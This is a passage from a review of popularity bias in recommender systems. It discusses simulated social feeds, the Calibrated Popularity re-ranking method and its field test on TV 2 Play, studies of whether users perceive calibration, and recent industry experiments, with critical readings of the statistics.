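Choosing the wrong unit of analysis can also make groups appear to differ when there is little evidence that they do. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts. When they treated every hourly count as a separate observation, views per follower differed between the two political sides (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰). When they gave each account a single value, the difference disappeared. They could not separate the effect of TikTok's choices from that of the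 audience's without the platform's own records.

### Larger networks and longer feeds

Competition for each slot depends on feed length and the number of posts. When Morini and colleagues doubled the feed to 24 posts, the share of posts shown rose from 38 to 76 per cent with newest first and from 74 to 95 per cent with popularity among followed accounts. With six-post feeds, the shares were 20 and 38 per cent respectively.

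Post lifetime had a smaller effect, mainly on the popularity rules. Extending it from 36 to 48 hours kept successful posts in their places longer, which cut the share of posts shown under the followed-popularity rule from 74 to 69 per cent.

The number of agents had a larger effect:

| Measure | 1,000 agents | 5,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first, posts shown | 38.5% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
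| Newest first, creators shown | 99.6% | 69.5% | 44.6% |
| Followed popularity, posts shown | 74.3% | 36.8% | 21.0% |
| Followed popularity, creators shown | 99.98% | 98.6% | 88.4% |
| Followed popularity, Gini for creators | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Similar users, posts shown | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The researchers kept the proportion of connected pairs constant, so the average agent has about 20 connections in the smallest network and 198 in the largest. Popularity matters much more when ten times as many followed accounts compete for the same seven slots. Reinforcement under the followed-popularity rule rose from 0.62 to 0.97, nearly as high as when all posts compete in one ranking. Followed accounts therefore protect less popular posts only when agents follow few accounts. The experiment can't separate the effect of following more accounts from that of having more agents, because both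 grew together.

### Agents that react at random

Reactions in the simulation are random and no post is better than another, so the link between early engagement and later exposure must come from the ranking rule and the feedback loop it creates. On Reddit, Chan and colleagues found that a post with twice as many votes in the past ten minutes as another had 161 per cent greater odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, but the posts that kept their places may have been better.

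The same assumption makes the similar-users rule look much fairer than it probably would be on a real platform. When likes are random, agents share no real tastes and no post builds a lasting audience for the rule to amplify. Earlier sections described recommenders of this type that strongly favoured popular films. Morini and colleagues warn against taking their result as evidence that real systems of this kind are free of popularity bias.

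Agents are also equally likely to choose any of the 12 posts, wherever it appears in the feed. In an experiment on trending feeds, *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that the top post drew a disproportionate share of attention regardless of its content. Adding this effect to the simulation would probably increase concentration under the popularity rules, since the top post would collect reactions faster than the others.

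*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) still found a large difference between ranking all posts together and ranking within a follower network, even with choosier agents that shared only posts above their own quality threshold. Switching from newest first to popularity ranking cut the share of posts that anyone saw from 16.9 to 0.2 per cent when all agents drew on one pool, but only from 7.5 to 3.5 per cent on a follower network. In the single pool, the average quality of what agents saw ranged from −0.24 to 0.44 across ten runs with identical settings, on a scale from −1 to 1, so early luck still decided which posts spread most. However, newest first showed more posts in the single pool than on the follower network, the reverse of what Morini and colleagues found. The two simulators gave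 more consistent results for the effect of popularity ranking than for coverage.

### Settings not fitted to a real platform

Morini and colleagues fitted the daily rhythm of activity to platform data, but not the rest of the agents' behaviour or the ranking formula. They describe the weighted mix as one illustrative configuration, whose results may not hold for other weights. The agents' shares do not spread posts to followers, whereas on Twitter retweets were among the most unequally distributed responses. Agents also cannot follow creators they discover, so exposure never brings a creator a larger audience.

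Other groups have begun to fit simulators to real data. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used YSocial with language-model agents and based its settings on records from Voat, a forum similar to Reddit. *If It Looks Like a User* (2026) fitted the activity of simulated users to real data, then checked whether the simulator reproduced other patterns, such as the ratio of posts to reshares. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) tuned its model on Mastodon and tested it on Bluesky, where its measures of network structure were off by 4 to 6 per cent. But the experiments used only 100 agents, and the results above changed greatly between 1,000 and 10,000 agents.

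## A field test on a film streaming service

The agents in the simulated social feed reacted at random, so they could not show how people respond to recommendations of less popular items. In *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023) tested this on TV 2 Play, the streaming service of a Norwegian national broadcaster. For just over three months, half of the users got film recommendations re-ranked to match their past mix of popular and less popular films. Their click rate stayed within about 4 per cent of the other half's, but the published results do not show whether the films they saw were less popular.

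Such field tests are rare. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) reviews 53 papers on matching recommendations to users' past preferences and finds four user studies and only one field test, the one at TV 2.

### How the method chooses a list

The method is Calibrated Popularity, which Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2021) introduced, although Corrêa da Silva and Jannach trace a very similar idea back to 2011. It starts with a longer list from an ordinary recommender and looks for the short list L with the highest value of

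(1 − λ) × Rel(L) − λ × J(P, Q(L))

Rel(L) is the sum of the recommender's predicted scores for the films on the list. P is the shares of head, middle and tail films in the user's history, and Q(L) is the same shares on the list. J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q(L), as in User Popularity Deviation (UPD). λ sets how much weight the match between P and Q(L) gets.

Suppose half the films in a user's history are hits and half are obscure, and the system must recommend two films. It can choose from two hits, with predicted scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and an obscure film with a predicted score of 0.5.

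| List | Rel(L) | J | Value at λ = 0.4 | Value at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hits | 1.7 | 0.31 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Better hit and obscure film | 1.4 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.14 |

At λ = 0.4 the method keeps both hits, and at 0.9 it replaces one with the obscure film. The same λ can have a different effect on another system, because J never exceeds 1 while Rel(L) depends on the scale of the scores and the length of the list. The field test used 0.9 to make the changes noticeable.

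### The offline comparison of 2022

Before the field test, much the same group compared three re-ranking methods on stored data. Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, used about 518,000 interactions between 9,408 TV 2 users and 1,795 films. They started from ALS, a form of matrix factorisation that TV 2 also uses, and re-ranked the lists of 1,000 users:

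| Method | Precision | UPD | ARP | APLT | Catalogue coverage | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS alone | 0.875 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.639 | 0.321 | 0.874 |
| Re-ranking method from 2019 | 0.818 | 0.358 | 0.100 | 0.956 | 0.343 | 0.850 |
| FA\*IR | 0.857 | 0.249 | 0.126 | 0.772 | 0.328 | 0.856 |
| Calibrated Popularity | 0.837 | 0.123 | 0.130 | 0.672 | 0.392 | 0.844 |

Calibrated Popularity more than halved the mismatch with users' tastes (UPD) but raised the long tail's share of the lists (APLT) only from 64 to 67 per cent. The 2019 method, which pushes long-tail items onto lists, raised that share to 96 per cent but made the mismatch worse. Results on a small MovieLens dataset followed the same pattern.

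A method can match users' tastes better without recommending less popular films more often. In an example with four users and five recommendations each, three users have watched only hits, and a fifth of the films the fourth user watched were hits. The original system gives everyone four hits and one less popular film. Perfect calibration gives the first three users five hits each, and the fourth user one hit and four less popular films. Each list then matches its user's history, but less popular films still fill four of the 20 places. If all four users had watched only hits, calibration would remove less popular films from the recommendations altogether.

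Calibrated Popularity achieved the highest catalogue coverage, because users with niche tastes received films that nobody had received before. But it lowered average popularity (ARP) by only 9 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the 2019 method. Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2021) found the reverse order on ARP, and the 2022 researchers suggest that differences in the data or the code may explain this.

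The printed formula for ACLT does not match its description, which defines it as the fraction of long-tail items that are recommended. The 2022 paper's code probably followed the description. By the formula, ACLT cannot be lower than APLT, but the paper reports ACLT values of 0.29 to 0.36 for the three methods and ALS, far below their APLT.

### The test on TV 2 Play

TV 2 wanted to recommend more of its catalogue. It judged recommendations by their click-through rate, measured here as the percentage of times the recommendation row was shown that led to a click. The researchers expected re-ranking to lower this rate. They split the active users into two groups of more than 10,000 each; TV 2 asked them not to publish the exact numbers. Group A kept the existing recommendations, and group B got the re-ranked version.

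A short trial showed that two settings common in academic papers did not work. The researchers had re-ranked ten films per user, but most changes fell near the end of the list, where few people scrolled, so they re-ranked only the top five. They had also defined the head as the most popular 20 per cent of films. This classed so many users as fans of popular films that fewer than 30 per cent of group B saw any change, so they lowered the cutoff to 5 per cent. They suspect that the usual 20 per cent seems reasonable offline because researchers first filter out items with few or no interactions.

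The main test had three periods. In the last one, the method replaced films with randomly chosen tail films, ignoring predicted scores.

| Period | Re-ranking in group B | Click rate, A | Click rate, B | Relative change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2022 to 19 January 2023 | Head is the top 5% | 24.87% | 25.18% | +1.25% | 0.06 |
| 19 January to 23 February | Head is the top 2.5% | 18.91% | 18.12% | −4.18% | 0.05 |
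| 1 to 29 March | Random tail films | 22.59% | 23.10% | +2.25% | 0.02 |

Klimashevskaia and colleagues conclude that a platform can promote less popular films without losing clicks. The results support that conclusion only weakly. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which check for a change in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would double them, leaving only the result for random films below 0.05. The figures for the second period are also inconsistent. A difference of 0.79 percentage points with the printed standard error of 0.16 points would give a test statistic of about 5, but the paper reports 1.59.

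Random tail films did at least as well as carefully chosen ones. The researchers suggest that people may click on unfamiliar films out of curiosity, and that high predicted scores may not mean that users are satisfied. A simpler possibility is that the films at the top of the row, which re-ranking mostly left alone, attract most of the clicks regardless of which films are beside them.

The drop in the second period has two possible causes. A lower cutoff counts fewer of a user's past films as hits, so the method recommends more of the less popular ones, perhaps too many. Group B had also been getting re-ranked lists for a month, and the novelty may have worn off. Group A's click rate varied by six percentage points between periods, so comparing the periods can't separate the two causes.

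### Fewer films shown, more films watched

The researchers also counted the different films that each group saw in its recommendations and the different films that it watched:

| Period | Shown to A | Shown to B | Watched by A | Watched by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 3,038 | 2,682 | 2,545 | 2,884 |
| Top 2.5% | 2,860 | 2,242 | 2,540 | 2,954 |
| Random tail films | 2,625 | 2,542 | 2,492 | 2,960 |

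Group B saw 3 to 22 per cent fewer different films than group A in every period, although the offline comparison had predicted higher coverage. The researchers think group A saw more films because its members scrolled further in search of something to watch. Offline coverage assumes that every user looks at the whole list and nothing beyond it, so it could not account for this difference in scrolling.

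Group B watched 13 to 19 per cent more distinct films than group A, which the researchers take as a sign that group B's recommendations were more novel. But in every period group B watched more distinct films than its recommendations had included. In the second period, at least 712 of the films it watched must have come from somewhere else, such as search or another part of the site. The re-ranked row may have encouraged people to explore, but the counts don't show whether it did, or whether the groups watched equally widely before the test.

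The paper gives no direct measure of popularity bias, such as ARP, APLT or UPD, for the lists that users saw. The University of Bergen's *PhD Candidate's Study on AI Bias Gains Wide Recognition* nevertheless describes the test as successfully reducing this bias. The offline results make that plausible.

### Do users notice?

A better match can make people happier with their recommendations only if they notice the difference. Ferwerda, Ingesson and colleagues (2023) studied this for music in *I Don't Care How Popular You Are!*. Their 170 participants rarely noticed popularity bias in the recommendation lists, according to Lesota, Escobedo and colleagues (2023) in *Computational Versus Perceived Popularity Miscalibration in Recommender Systems*.

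Lesota and colleagues got a different result when they asked about popularity more directly. They gave 56 Last.fm users five lists of ten tracks, each from a different recommender, and asked how far they agreed with statements about each list. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that a list had many popular items ranged from 2.1, for a recommender that deliberately chose obscure tracks, to 4.3, for a neural network. So participants could tell the lists apart. The researchers then compared the judgements with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each list and the user's history:

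| Participants' judgement | Rank correlation with the computed mismatch |
|---|---|
| The list has a lot of popular items | 0.44 |
| Number of tracks marked too popular or too unpopular | 0.32 |
| The list matches my preferences | 0.03 |
| The list has a lot of unpopular items | −0.10 |

The computed mismatch therefore gives some indication of whether a list feels full of hits, but almost none of whether people like it. The last row is less informative than it looks because the researchers left the obscure recommender out of this analysis. Too few participants knew its tracks, and leaving it out removed most of the lists that could have seemed too unpopular. The correlations also come from 35 people who each judged four lists, so the 140 data points are not independent.

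Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024), in *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*, tested Calibrated Popularity itself with 40 Spotify users. Each user picked five songs from each of three 25-song lists. One list came from RankALS, and the other two re-ranked its results, one with Calibrated Popularity and one with FA\*IR. Calibrated Popularity cut the average mismatch from 0.25 to 0.01, and participants did not perceive its lists as different. FA\*IR filled about 80 per cent of its lists with tail songs, and participants noticed the change and found those songs less familiar. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three lists.

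Unfamiliar songs lowered the perceived quality of the recommendations, but they also gave people a stronger sense of discovering music, which raised it. The task asked people to look for new songs, so discovery may matter less to someone who wants background music. The method also may not have matched people's actual tastes. Spotify supplied only 50 top songs per user, so the researchers used Spotify's own recommendations to extend each profile to about 1,100 songs on average, which made the profiles largely Spotify's estimates of taste.

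The largest of these calibration studies, *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations* (Alves, Jannach and colleagues, 2024), asked 500 people to rate at least seven films and then choose one to watch from a list. Some lists included more films that were less popular or had small budgets. People chose these films roughly in proportion to how many the list contained, and they rated the quality of these lists no lower. They did not see the lists as fairer unless a message explained the aim. The rating screens showed only less popular and moderately popular films, though people could search for others, so their profiles may have understated how much they liked hits.

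The results can also depend on the situation. In an earlier study of hotel recommendations with 382 participants, popular hotels satisfied people most in low season.

Clicks and ratings do not separate wanting to see a film from expecting to like it, so *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) asked people about one film at a time. They said whether they knew the film, how interested they were in streaming it and, if they had not seen it, how they expected to rate it. Such answers could show whether people want the obscure films that ordinary test data count as unwanted.

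### Field tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent company tests have mostly changed how a system selects or scores candidates instead of re-ranking a finished list. *Finding Interest Needle in Popularity Haystack* (2025) corrected a video recommender for how often it had shown each item. Recommendations favouring popular videos fell by 40 per cent, and engagement held steady.

*Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026) tested a new way of finding candidate videos. Exposure rose by 279 per cent for videos with fewer than 5,000 views, the lowest popularity band, and fell by 2 per cent for those with more than 100,000. Likes, shares and similar responses rose by 0.08 per cent. The 279 per cent gain probably reflects very low initial exposure, since a 2 per cent fall among the most popular videos frees few impressions for others.

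YouTube has tackled a related problem, the tendency to recommend what a user already knows. Correcting for familiarity does not necessarily reduce popularity bias, because a creator who is new to the user may be famous. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that the correction increased exposure of creators in tests and kept engagement stable.

The 2025 Netflix experiment, in which updates to the recommender moved recommendations away from the biggest hits, provides the most detail on how viewers responded. Aridor and colleagues report that viewing hours rose by 0.37 per cent and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2 per cent. Concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of the titles' shares, fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations but only 1.2 per cent for plays. Viewers also finished more titles and gave more "thumbs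 up", although the share of titles that got a "thumbs up" fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays were of titles people cared about less and would otherwise not have started.
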